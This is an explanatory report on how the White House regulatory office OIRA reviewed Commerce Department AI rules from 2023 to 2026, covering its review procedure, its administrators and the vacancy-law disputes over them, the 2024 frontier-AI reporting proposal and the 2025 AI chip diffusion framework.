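# White House regulatory review of Commerce Department AI rules: OIRA and its administrators, 2023–2026

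## How OIRA reviews a Commerce Department rule

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office inside the White House's budget agency, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews significant federal rules before agencies may publish them. It also approves or rejects the forms and reports that agencies want to require from the public. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes export controls, including those on advanced computer chips, and surveys the defense industrial base. Three of its recent drafts on artificial intelligence went to OIRA: a September 2024 proposal to require developers of the largest AI models to report to the government every quarter; the January 2025 AI diffusion framework, which required licenses worldwide for advanced AI chips; and a draft replacement for that framework, which BIS submitted in February 2026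 and withdrew in March.

A budget office came to review chip controls by historical accident. Congress created OIRA in the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 to limit the government's demands for information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)* (2025). A few months later, President Ronald Reagan ordered most agencies to send OMB their draft rules before publication, and his administration assigned the reviews to OIRA. President Bill Clinton replaced Reagan's order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which still sets the procedure. OIRA therefore has statutory power over paperwork, but it reviews rules under presidential orders that any President can rewrite.

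The President appoints the OIRA administrator, and since 1986 the Senate has had to confirm the choice. Nearly everyone else in the office is a career official. OIRA had the equivalent of 55 full-time staff in fiscal year 2023, down from 90 in 1981.

### Why the order reaches export rules

Export controls on non-defense goods can be subject to OIRA review. BIS defends its chip controls on grounds of national security and foreign policy, and the White House's *Executive Order 12866* (1993) generally excludes from its definition of a regulation any rule that pertains to "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". But the same clause keeps some of those rules within the definition, including regulations "involving the import or export of non-defense articles and services".

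The order does not define "non-defense articles", but on any ordinary reading the term includes chips sold to commercial data centers. Practice fits that reading. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published the AI diffusion framework, the entry in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules, marked it as significant, the category that must go to OIRA. The administrator may exempt further categories of rules, so the order does not guarantee that OIRA will review every chip rule.

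The review matters more for BIS than for most agencies because BIS faces few other checks before it publishes a rule. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to publish a proposal, take comments and respond to them, and it lets people challenge the result in court. Under the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section for the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS's export control functions are exempt from both the notice-and-comment and the judicial review provisions, with two listed exceptions. The 1979 export law had much the same exemption, but its section of the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, also included a statement, absent from the 2018 section, that Congress intended export rules to be published as proposals where practicable, with a meaningful chance to comment before they took effect.

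BIS can therefore issue an export control that takes effect immediately and ask for comments afterwards. It did so with the diffusion framework, an interim final rule that took legal effect on January 13, 2025, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register. BIS accepted comments until mid-May.

Congress did keep one check for itself. The President must notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee in advance of any proposed amendment to the export regulations, and explain its intent and rationale. The section gives the committees no power to hold the amendment up, though, which leaves OIRA's review as the main formal point at which anyone outside BIS can stop or alter an export rule before it binds. (BIS's industrial surveys rest on a different law, and the 2024 reporting rule went out as a proposal for comment.)

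### From draft to publication

Review begins when an agency sends OIRA a list of its planned rules, marking those it considers significant. OIRA then has ten working days to mark others as significant, and its administrator can waive review of any rule the agency marked.

A rule is significant under the White House order of 1993 if it may do any one of these things:

- have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or materially harm the economy, a sector of it, jobs, competition, public health, the environment or other levels of government;
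- conflict with what another agency is doing or planning;
- materially change the budgetary impact of entitlements, grants, user fees or loan programs;
- raise "novel legal or policy issues".

The last test is broad. A first-of-its-kind control on AI model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) could qualify even if it cost industry almost nothing.

The agency then submits the draft text, an explanation of why the rule is needed, and an assessment of its costs and benefits. For a rule that meets the first test, the agency must also quantify those costs and benefits as far as it can and explain why it prefers its approach to the alternatives.

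According to the Congressional Research Service, OIRA may send a draft rule to other parts of OMB, other White House offices and departments with an interest in the subject. The order's list of presidential advisers on regulation includes the national security adviser and the science adviser, who both have reason to care about a chip rule. If agencies disagree and the administrator cannot settle the dispute, it goes to the President, or to the Vice President at the President's request. Only the OMB director or the head of an agency with a stake in the dispute can refer it to them.

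Outsiders can also try to influence the text at this stage. OIRA's public question-and-answer page, *Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, describes a policy of meeting any party that wants to discuss a rule under review. Only the administrator or a designee may hold such a meeting, and OIRA must invite someone from the agency that wrote the rule. OIRA forwards written material from outsiders to the agency within ten working days. It treats drafts under review as deliberative and does not release them, so a chip company may be lobbying against a text it has not seen.

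The order gives OIRA 90 calendar days to review a proposed or final rule, or 45 days if OIRA has already reviewed the same information and the facts have not materially changed. It sets no minimum, so a review can end within days. The OMB director can extend the period once, by up to 30 days. The agency head can also request an extension, and OIRA reads the order as allowing that extension to be indefinite.

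Unless a law requires otherwise, the agency may not publish a rule until OIRA waives or completes its review. On paper, the agency may also publish if the review period ends and OIRA has not returned the draft. An agency that wants to publish sooner has to appeal to the President.

### How reviews end

OIRA records most reviews under one of four outcomes. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* compiles OIRA's counts for all agencies.

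| Outcome | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with change | 506 | 486 | 325 |
| Consistent without change | 36 | 24 | 23 |
| Withdrawn | 21 | 16 | 86 |
| Returned | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All completed reviews | 575 | 554 | 450 |

(The few reviews missing from the rows above ended under other codes, nearly all of them for a statutory or court deadline.)

"Consistent" means that OIRA cleared the rule, and "with change" means that the published or cleared text differs from the draft the agency submitted. The order requires agencies to identify the substantive changes made during review and, separately, those made at OIRA's suggestion, which implies that the two can differ. Some changes come from other departments, and some from the agency reconsidering its own draft. The order therefore supports a weaker reading of the label than Ballotpedia's, which is that OIRA approved a rule's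 intent but changed its content. Almost nine in ten reviews in 2023 and 2024 ended this way, and the change could be anything from a corrected cross-reference to a rewritten licensing threshold, so readers can learn very little about a BIS rule from the label.

The administrator can return a rule for reconsideration, with a letter naming the provision of the order on which OIRA relies. OIRA can do this if the analysis is weak, or if the rule conflicts with another agency's work or does not fit the President's priorities. It returned no rules from 2017 through 2025.

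Formally, the agency decides whether to withdraw its draft. It may do so at any point in the review, and may later resubmit the draft or drop it. OIRA does not have to issue a public letter about a withdrawal, and it refers questions to the agency. Withdrawals are concentrated in the months when the presidency changes hands. January accounted for 67 of the 90 withdrawals in 2021 and 71 of the 86 in 2025. Withdrawals are uncommon in other months, and their causes are hard to know, because the entry looks the same whether the agency expected a return letter or changed its mind unprompted.

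### The second approval, for reporting requirements

A rule that makes companies report to the government needs OIRA's approval twice. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nearly every executive agency must get OIRA's approval before it starts a "collection of information", which includes putting identical questions or reporting requirements to ten or more people or firms, whether answers are voluntary or compulsory. The Congressional Research Service notes that this includes collections written into rules.

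For an ordinary information collection, the agency publishes a notice and takes comments for 60 days. It then submits the collection to OIRA for approval and publishes a second notice, which opens another 30 days of comment. OIRA asks whether the agency needs the information to do its job, whether the information will have practical use, and whether the agency has kept the burden down. Approval lasts up to three years and comes with a control number that the agency must display.

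When the collection is part of a proposed rule, OIRA can also choose an option it calls "file comment". It withholds approval for now and instructs the agency to resubmit the request with the final rule. This allows a proposed reporting requirement to go out for public comment without OIRA committing to approve it.

Clearance under Executive Order 12866 lets the agency publish a rule, but the agency also needs OIRA's approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act to enforce any reporting the rule requires. If OIRA disapproves a collection of information, the agency may not go ahead with it, and nobody can be penalized for failing to respond. Companies could therefore ignore a quarterly reporting duty for AI developers that lacked this approval, even if the rule had been cleared and published. OIRA approves the vast majority of requests to collect information, and it can have more than 1,000 under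 review at a time.

### What Biden and Trump changed

President Joe Biden narrowed the definition of a significant rule in April 2023. *Executive Order 14094* (2023) raised the economic threshold from $100 million to $200 million a year, adjusted every three years for economic growth. It also changed the test for novel issues so that a rule qualified on policy grounds only if the OIRA administrator specifically authorized review in that case. ExecutiveGov (2023) quoted Richard Revesz, then the administrator, as writing that the higher threshold was meant to focus OIRA's and agencies' resources "where they are most beneficial".

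Biden's order also dealt with lobbying during review. It directed the administrator to make it easier for groups that had not requested meetings before to do so. It suggested publishing the meeting data in machine-readable form and discouraging repeat meetings with the same party on the same rule.

President Donald Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, the first day of the new term, as Ballotpedia's *Executive Order 14094* entry records. The $100 million threshold and the broad test for novel issues came back. BIS had published both its reporting proposal and the diffusion framework while Biden's definition was in force; the 2026 draft came under the older one. (Readers who check this may run into a snag: the Congressional Research Service was still printing the $200 million wording in May 2025.)

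Eleven days after the revocation, Trump issued *Executive Order 14192* (2025), which requires an agency that proposes or issues a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones for repeal. It also caps the total cost of new rules, which for fiscal year 2025 had to be "significantly less than zero". The order exempts rules on military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs or immigration functions.

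This exemption resembles the one in Clinton's order but does not exclude exports of non-defense goods. A chip control can therefore be exempt from the ten-for-one requirement and still have to go through OIRA. The ten-for-one order does not name export controls, and it leaves guidance on what counts as a regulation to the OMB director, so OMB, which houses OIRA, decides whether a particular BIS rule is exempt.

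### What the public can see

Anyone can look up basic details of a review while it is open. According to its *Regulatory Review Disclosure* page, OIRA provides a daily updated list of rules under review, a list of reviews concluded in the past 30 days, and the subject, date and participants of each meeting with outsiders. A typical entry, such as the one under *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* for a Homeland Security fee rule submitted in August 2026, gives the rule's title, date of receipt, stage of rulemaking and whether it is economically significant, but none of its text.

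After publishing a rule, the agency must release the analysis it gave OIRA and identify, "in a complete, clear, and simple manner", the substantive changes between the draft it submitted and the rule it issued. It must separately identify the changes made at OIRA's suggestion. OIRA must also release, after publication, all the documents it exchanged with the agency during the review, although on its *Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* page it promises only "certain documents".

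Under Clinton's executive order, an agency has to disclose information about its draft only after it issues the rule. OIRA has to release documents once the agency issues the rule or announces that it will not. If an agency withdraws a draft and announces nothing, neither the agency nor OIRA has to disclose what the draft contained or why the agency withdrew it. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so outsiders cannot sue under it for this information.

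## Who has led OIRA since 2023

Four people are known to have run OIRA since January 2023. The Senate confirmed only the first of them, Richard Revesz.

| Head of OIRA | Status | In charge | BIS AI drafts under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Revesz | Senate-confirmed | January 2023 to January 20, 2025 | AI developer reporting rule; AI diffusion framework |
| Dominic Mancini | Acting | From January 20, 2025 | None of the three |
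| Jeffrey Clark | Acting | From February 26 or March 3, 2025, to November 2025 | None of the three |
| Mark Paoletta | Temporary | From November 2025; end date unknown | 2026 draft replacement rule |

### What the administrator decides

The administrator can waive review of a rule, return it to the agency, or exempt whole categories of rules. Career staff do most of the other work. According to NYU Law's *Richard Revesz talks about putting his scholarship into practice*, the office had 50 career employees and 10 political appointees under Revesz. The office passes edits and comments between the agency and other reviewers, as Revesz (2024) described in *Managing Regulatory Review in the Biden Administration*. Disputes that staff cannot settle go to more senior officials.

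Perhaps very few of those staff work on security rules. The Congressional Research Service found 62 people listed at OIRA in January 2025, about four of them (6.5%) in the transportation and security branch. Judging by its name, that branch is the closest match for export controls, but a third of the staff had no branch listed.

Staff also help to decide which rules OIRA reviews. John Graham, who headed the office under President George W. Bush, and Paul Noe, then his counselor, write in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* (2026) that an OIRA desk officer (a career reviewer) could traditionally insist on reviewing a rule because it raised novel issues. Biden's 2023 order reserved that decision for the administrator personally, which Graham and Noe call "essentially a political test of significance". They saw no evidence that desk officers had misused the power.

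Revesz therefore personally controlled one of the ways a rule could qualify for review while both Biden-era AI rules were at OIRA. No document shows that he used this power for either rule, and a rule could also qualify on other grounds, such as its economic effect.

The administrator reports to the OMB director, who can extend reviews and refer disputes upward. The power over paperwork also belongs to the director, but the Paperwork Reduction Act requires the director to delegate it to the administrator.

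### Richard Revesz

Revesz has taught law at New York University since 1985 and is a former dean of its law school. He founded the school's Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank that works on cost-benefit analysis, and co-wrote two books on the subject. Biden nominated him 600 days into his presidency. The Senate confirmed him by voice vote on December 21, 2022, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *When Might President Trump Nominate an OIRA Administrator*.

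Revesz wanted to change OIRA's reputation. He told Bogardus (2025), in *Meet the man who changed Biden's regs game*, that people had seen the office as "an enemy of regulations". He thought its job was to make sure that rules rested on sound analysis and delivered the highest net benefits.

His main change to that analysis was a new version of Circular A-4, OMB's instructions to agencies on weighing costs and benefits. OIRA finished the revision, the first in twenty years, in November 2023. It changed the guidance on discounting, on who gains and loses from a rule, and on effects agencies cannot express in money.

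Discounting matters most for rules whose costs come early and whose benefits come late. A $100 benefit thirty years away counts as about $13 today at a discount rate of 7% a year, and about $55 at 2%. Revesz thought the old guidance set the rate too high, which biased results against regulation. When critics accused OMB of politicizing the circular, he replied that refusing to update it would have been the political choice. The Trump administration revoked the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text.

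Revesz also oversaw an interagency estimate of the harm done by a ton of greenhouse gas emissions, and the office routinely met with outsiders online. Graham and Noe, who disagree with several of the Biden-era changes, expect the online meetings to last.

Revesz also wanted to issue rules quickly, because his research had shown that a successor could easily undo those issued late in a presidency, partly because Congress can overturn recent rules by an expedited procedure. He told NYU Law that the administration had therefore issued a disproportionate share of its 2024 rules by the end of April. Both Commerce AI rules came later, with BIS proposing the reporting rule in September and issuing the diffusion framework in the administration's last full week.

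Revesz headed the office that reviewed the two rules, but his personal part in them is undocumented. He is not known to have commented publicly on either one. In the 2024 lecture, he named artificial intelligence among the initiatives that required agencies to work together, but he did not mention chips or reporting requirements.

He left on January 20, 2025, and returned to the Institute for Policy Integrity as faculty director, Bogardus (2025) reported the next day in *Biden's rules chief returns to think tank*.

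### Mancini, Clark and Paoletta

Dominic Mancini took over the same day. The CDO Council's official biography, *Dominic Mancini*, describes him as OIRA's permanent deputy administrator, the top career job in the office. He had served as acting administrator under earlier presidents. He left no known statement of his own approach to review. His end date is uncertain. The Office of Management and Budget's *Submission Under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* (2025), a form for notifying Congress and its audit agency about a vacancy, gives February 12 as the date acting service ended. The Center for Biological Diversity (2025), a conservation group, dates the handover to March 3.

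The sources also differ on when Jeffrey Clark began. OMB's form for him, another *Submission Under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* (2025), gives February 26, but an OMB spokesperson later gave March 3.

Clark had been a Justice Department official in Trump's first term and then a lawyer at a private advocacy center. He is best known for taking part in Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 election, and a District of Columbia disciplinary board recommended his disbarment over some of his actions.

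Clark's approach to review rested on presidential control and speed. Clark (2025), in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, told agencies how to carry out Trump's order extending OIRA review to independent regulators. The memo opens with the statement that 'The entire "executive Power" belongs to the President alone.'

In an October 2025 memo, Clark shortened the limit for reviewing deregulatory actions from the usual 90 days to 28, or 14 for repeals of rules that are unlawful on their face (E&E News, *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda*). He also urged agencies to skip public comment when repealing rules they considered unlawful (The Regulatory Review, *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process*). Stuart Shapiro of Rutgers University objected that the memo tells OIRA "to turn a blind eye" when good analysis shows that deregulation is costly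 (Yahoo News, *The Peak of Trump's Fact-Free Vendetta Against Regulation*, 2025).

The advice on public comment changed little for BIS, because its export rules are already exempt from the comment requirement. The deadlines could matter more, because a rule that loosened chip controls might count as deregulatory and get the 28-day limit. No known document applies the memo to an AI rule, however.

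Mark Paoletta, OMB's general counsel, replaced Clark in November 2025. Paoletta had signed both vacancy forms. His clients in private practice had included Ginni Thomas, the wife of Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas. He is not known to have stated a view on regulatory review. Bravender (2025), in *Meet the new White House reg boss*, expected him to keep pursuing Trump's deregulatory agenda under OMB director Russell Vought.

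Clark stayed on as associate administrator until March 4, 2026 (Bravender 2026, *Jeff Clark exits White House regs office*). He was still at OIRA when BIS submitted its draft replacement rule in February. Nothing published connects either man to what happened to the draft.

### The limit on acting service

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 limits who may temporarily fill a Senate-confirmed post, and for how long. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, monitors compliance with the time limit and explains the rules in *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* (2022). The "first assistant" to the vacant post takes over automatically unless the President picks another Senate-confirmed official or a senior employee of the agency who worked there for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy. Acting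 service normally ends after 210 days, or 300 if the vacancy arises around a change of president, but a nomination allows more time. Without a nomination, the post must stay empty after the limit, and only the head of the agency may perform the post's exclusive duties.

That GAO decision concerned the Biden administration. In April 2021 Biden had designated Sharon Block, an OIRA associate administrator, as acting administrator. OMB concluded in October that she had not worked there long enough before the vacancy to qualify, and she dropped the acting title. Under the law, Mancini had therefore been the acting head until the time limit expired on November 15. OIRA kept listing him as acting administrator on paperwork approvals until December 7. OMB called this a clerical mistake, but GAO still found a violation.

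OMB then had no acting administrator and delegated the duties that the law allowed it to, first to Block and then to Mancini. In *Rewiring Regulation*, Rahman (2024) describes also holding the administrator's duties by delegation before Revesz arrived.

The same deadline fell in mid-November 2025. On November 18, PEER (2025), an environmental group that represents public employees, wrote to Vought that Clark had overstayed the limit and had never qualified. PEER asked OMB to withdraw the decisions Clark had issued under the title. Two days later, the Center for Biological Diversity asked GAO to rule on both points.

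OMB spokesperson Rachel Cauley defended Clark's eligibility in a statement that the Center quoted, saying that OMB had made him a "first assistant" on March 3 and that he had automatically become acting head. The Center replied that the first assistant is the deputy administrator, Mancini. GAO's 2022 decision supports the Center, because GAO accepted the deputy as first assistant based on long practice, and OMB confirmed the designation in writing that February. But GAO did not decide whether OMB could name a different first assistant once the post was empty, as OMB seems to have done.

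The complaint about Clark's eligibility is also more serious than the complaint that he overstayed. He could have overstayed by at most about two weeks, because Paoletta took over that month. If Clark never qualified, the problem lasted nearly nine months.

Bravender wrote that the switch to Paoletta appeared to have "reset the clock". That seems inconsistent with the Act as GAO describes it, because the time limit runs from the start of the vacancy, not from each new official's first day. Paoletta could have run the office on delegated duties, as Biden's appointees did, but it is unclear from public accounts whether OMB chose that arrangement.

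GAO is not known to have answered the Center. It still enforces the limit, and in October 2026 it issued another *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act*, this one about an Education Department post. In November 2026 Trump chose Eric Ueland, an OMB deputy, to lead GAO for a 15-year term (Heckman, 2026, *Trump taps OMB deputy to lead GAO amid rushed selection process*). If Ueland takes the post, he will oversee any GAO ruling on the conduct of his former agency.

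Under the Act, if an unauthorized official performs an exclusive duty of the office, the action has "no force or effect", and a properly appointed successor cannot ratify it. PEER cited a 2020 case in which a federal court in Montana reversed some of William Perry Pendley's actions after finding that he had unlawfully led the Bureau of Land Management.

The threat to rules that OIRA cleared under Clark looks smaller. The Act covers only duties that a statute or regulation assigns to that officer alone, whereas OIRA reviews rules under an executive order and the agency issues them. A challenger would have a stronger case against decisions that rest on the administrator's statutory powers. The government could reply that the OMB director delegates even those powers, but it might lose, because the Montana court rejected an argument from delegation. The question matters little for the AI rules,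 because none of the three BIS drafts was under review while Clark was acting administrator.

### Has OIRA lost weight to Vought?

Legal Planet's *The Decline and Fall of the "Regulatory Czar"* (2026), a post on an environmental law blog, argues that OIRA has become "a minor outpost" of Vought's OMB. According to the post, the administration has all but abandoned cost-benefit analysis by refusing to quantify the benefits of rules, which leaves the office without its main purpose. The post also notes that the office's website did not name its head. The post identified Clark as the person in charge, although by Bravender's account Paoletta had taken over two months earlier. Clark may have kept running the office day to day, but Bravender's account is the better evidence on who held the job.

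Some of this evidence is weak. A missing name on a website shows neglect rather than a loss of power. An empty post also has a precedent, since Biden named no one for his first 600 days, though Trump passed that mark in September 2026 with no known nominee.

OIRA's authority expanded in 2025, when Trump brought independent regulators under its review. The number of reviews it completed fell by about a fifth that year, but it still completed hundreds. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) lists rules still awaiting review in May 2026.

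Graham and Noe go further and argue that OIRA matters more than before, because courts now demand better reasoning from agencies and the office can help supply it. They admit that their years at OIRA may bias them. Their argument also barely applies to chip controls, because these are largely exempt from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act.

The claim of decline is more convincing about the administrator than about the office. Agencies still need OIRA's clearance to publish significant rules. But a temporary head who is also the OMB director's lawyer has less independent standing than a confirmed administrator and is less likely to resist the director. It is not publicly known how often, if ever, Vought has overruled OIRA.

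### Who leads OIRA in December 2026

Paoletta is the last person publicly identified as head of OIRA, and he has since also become acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. He was already the bureau's top lawyer when a staff email of May 29, 2026, named him deputy director, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Reshuffles Senior Officials in Prelude to Vought's Exit* (2026). Vought was also the bureau's acting director until his term ended on August 1. Paoletta then succeeded him, Berry (2026) reported in *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*.

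The Texas Bankers Association's *Paoletta is new CFPB acting director* (2026) still described him as OMB's general counsel that month and did not mention OIRA. There is no known announcement that he has left OIRA, that someone has succeeded him, or that anyone has been nominated as administrator. He may still run the office alongside his other jobs, or someone else may run it under a delegation. If no one has been nominated since January 2025, the Vacancies Act leaves the administrator's exclusive duties to Vought.

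## The reporting proposal and the AI diffusion framework under Biden

BIS sent OIRA two AI rules while Revesz ran the office. BIS published the reporting rule as a proposal, and it never became binding. The diffusion framework took legal effect a week before Biden left office, although companies had until May 2025 to comply.

### The reporting mandate and the 2024 survey

The reporting rule began with Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Secretary to collect information from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. The Secretary also had to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of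 parameters that is good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President make sure American industry can supply the national defense. The law allows the government to demand reports and records from companies, including for studies of what the industrial base can do. An earlier executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

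BIS first used the power on January 26, 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. It later called this a "pilot survey" in a press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). By September, major AI developers and computing providers had sent initial responses, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

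BIS therefore did not need a new rule to get its first answers. The rule would have made the reporting permanent and required any company that crossed a threshold to report without being asked, whereas BIS had chosen which companies to survey.

### What the proposal would have required

BIS released the proposal on September 9, 2024, and published it in the Federal Register (2024) two days later. It would have applied to any U.S. person, including companies and individuals, who did either of these things or planned to within six months:

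- train an AI model using more than 10^26 computational operations;
- acquire, develop or come to possess a computing cluster with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

A cluster running at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or just under twelve days, to reach the training threshold of 10^26 operations. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so training would take longer. Biden's order had set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and BIS planned to cover those models in a separate survey.

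Companies would have reported in two stages. Each quarter, by January 15, April 15, July 15 or October 15, a company would email BIS about any covered activity planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer. It would have 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company that had stopped its covered activity would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

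BIS did not publish the questions, but the proposal listed topics the questions had to address: training activities and the security around them, who owned and held the model weights, the results of red-team tests (deliberate attempts to find dangerous capabilities or flaws), and other information about safety, reliability or national security risks. The questions could also cover other topics. BIS promised to treat the answers as confidential.

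These are unusual topics for a survey of the defense industry, so BIS had to connect them to the Defense Production Act. It argued that military equipment, signals intelligence and cybersecurity products already used AI, so the government needed to know which models would be available, whether they worked reliably and how well companies protected them. It also wanted to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons. That last argument is the furthest from an ordinary study of industrial capacity, but it best explains the questions about dangerous capabilities.

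### The burden estimate and the test for significance

BIS estimated that the reporting would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. It believed that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology companies. With 15 companies, the average would be about 333 hours each per year. BIS expected more companies to cross the thresholds as the technology advanced, though it could raise the thresholds.

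The proposal includes a finding that it was a significant regulatory action under Executive Order 12866, but does not name the test it met. It most likely qualified because it raised policy issues important enough for central review, the test that needed Revesz's authorization. It can hardly have met the economic test, which under Biden started at $200 million a year, since 5,000 hours would cost $2.5 million even at $500 an hour.

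Reporting rules also need a second approval, under the Paperwork Reduction Act. BIS planned to rely on one it already held for its surveys of the defense industry, OMB control number 0694-0119, and saw no need to change that approval's overall burden or cost estimates. Most surveys under that number ask about topics such as employment, supply chains and finances. The AI questions would have been very different and would have recurred every quarter. OIRA might still have checked the questionnaire itself, since BIS describes earlier surveys as having been "cleared under this generic collection".

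### Why it remained a proposal

The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, after 30 days. BIS then had 101 days before the change of president to consider the comments, settle the text and, because the rule was significant, send the final version through OIRA, but it did not finish. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024) reports that the fall 2024 regulatory agenda listed the rule at the final-rule stage, which means only that a final rule was the next planned step.

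BIS has given no known explanation. It was working on several chip rules in the same weeks and may have put them first. But the proposal's contact was in the office that handles industrial surveys, so the proposal and the chip rules may not have needed the same staff.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. That removed the instruction to collect the reports and much of the proposal's stated purpose, but it left in place the Defense Production Act and the separate order that had delegated the survey power to Commerce. BIS could probably have continued under those authorities if the new administration had wanted the rule, though it would have had to rewrite the justification.

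The Trump administration's spring 2025 agenda still listed the proposal at the final-rule stage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (September 2025). The listing is weak evidence that anyone meant to finish the rule, because many entries carry over from one agenda to the next. BIS is not known to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal since. As of December 2026, the proposal appears dormant, and it imposes no duty on anyone.

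### What the diffusion framework required

The diffusion framework was meant to control where companies could build large AI computing capacity. BIS announced it on January 13, 2025, and published it two days later. It required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended mostly on the destination and the buyer.

Breaking Defense's *White House tries to tighten AI export controls amidst industry outrage* describes three groups of countries. Eighteen close allies and partners, including Japan, France and Taiwan, could buy chips without restriction. Most other countries faced limits. The remaining 22, which included China and Russia and were all under U.S. arms embargoes, stayed under the existing controls and got none of the new exceptions.

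Most of the detail concerned the middle group of about 120 countries. As MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported, the main allowances were:

| Buyer | Allowance |
|---|---|
| Small orders | Up to about 1,700 advanced chips with no license, not counted against the national cap |
| Buyers without verified status | Up to about 50,000 chips per country |
| National verified end users (companies based outside the countries of concern that met security standards) | Up to about 320,000 chips over two years |
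| Universal verified end users (companies based in allied countries that met the same standards) | Up to 7% of their worldwide AI computing capacity in any one country |

BIS measured the limits in total processing power, so the chip counts are equivalents that depend on the model of chip.

The framework also put export controls on AI model weights for the first time. It covered only closed-weight models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with 10^26 or more operations, about the same threshold as in the reporting proposal. Exporting these weights to any destination required a license unless an exception applied. BIS would presume denial except for a list of allies, according to Mondaq's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*.

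The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) as an interim final rule with immediate legal effect. However, exporters did not have to comply until May 15, the day comments closed, and a few of the security conditions for data centers did not apply until January 2026. BIS said the delay would give companies time to study the rule and comment before they had to comply. The docket recorded 67 comments.

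The delay made the framework resemble a proposal in practice, but its legal form still mattered. The new administration could leave the reporting proposal alone and nothing would happen. If it left the framework alone, the requirements would start on May 15. (BIS announced that month that it would not enforce them.)

### How the government classed its cost

The Federal Register entry for the framework (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) marks it as significant and links to the spring 2025 agenda, which lists the rule as "Other Significant", meaning significant for some reason other than its economic effect. By then the agenda item described the plan to rescind the framework, so the January draft may have had a different label. If it had the same label, BIS did not have to give OIRA the full quantified comparison of costs and benefits that Executive Order 12866 requires for the most expensive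 rules.

Companies expected very large costs. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the cloud company Oracle, predicted that the framework would shrink the global chip market for U.S. firms by 80%. He linked to a newspaper article but showed no calculation, so the number is better read as a sign of Oracle's alarm than as an estimate. Still, a rule that limited chip sales to most of the world could plausibly have cost more than $200 million a year.

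### How long OIRA had the drafts

OIRA's *Regulatory Review Disclosure* site should list the dates, outcomes and outside meetings for both reviews. Press and law-firm accounts of the two rules omit these details. Readers can search the site by the rules' identification numbers, 0694-AJ55 for the reporting rule and 0694-AJ90 for the framework.

OIRA must have cleared the draft reporting proposal or waived review by the time BIS released it on September 9, 2024. Those accounts do not give the date BIS submitted the draft, so the number of days in review is not established.

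Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS had sent the draft framework "for interagency review in early December" 2024. If this refers to OIRA's review, it lasted at most 43 days, counting from December 1 to the announcement on January 13, less than half the 90 days the order allows. The report does not mention OIRA, though, and BIS may have consulted other departments separately.

It is also unclear whether any company met with OIRA about either draft. The known lobbying on the framework was directed at other officials. On December 20, 2024, after reports of the coming rule, a coalition of technology trade groups sent its objections to Jeffrey Zients, the White House chief of staff, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, in SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024). Another group of associations attributed the plan to the National Security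 Council and BIS in *Leading Industry Associations Call on Administration to Cease Publication*, from the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC), which represents companies that trade abroad. These letters suggest that the industry saw the national security staff as the people to persuade, but they do not rule out meetings with OIRA.

### What changed before publication

Glueck wrote eight days before the announcement and had evidently seen a draft. Comparing his description with the published rule shows some of what changed late in the process.

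| Feature | Draft, according to Glueck | Published rule |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Export Control Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion | Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion |
| Time before companies had to comply | 60 days from publication | 120 days from publication |
| Favored countries | 20 | 18 |
| Low-volume exception | Limits shared by all exporters to a country | Up to about 1,700 chips a year for each buyer |

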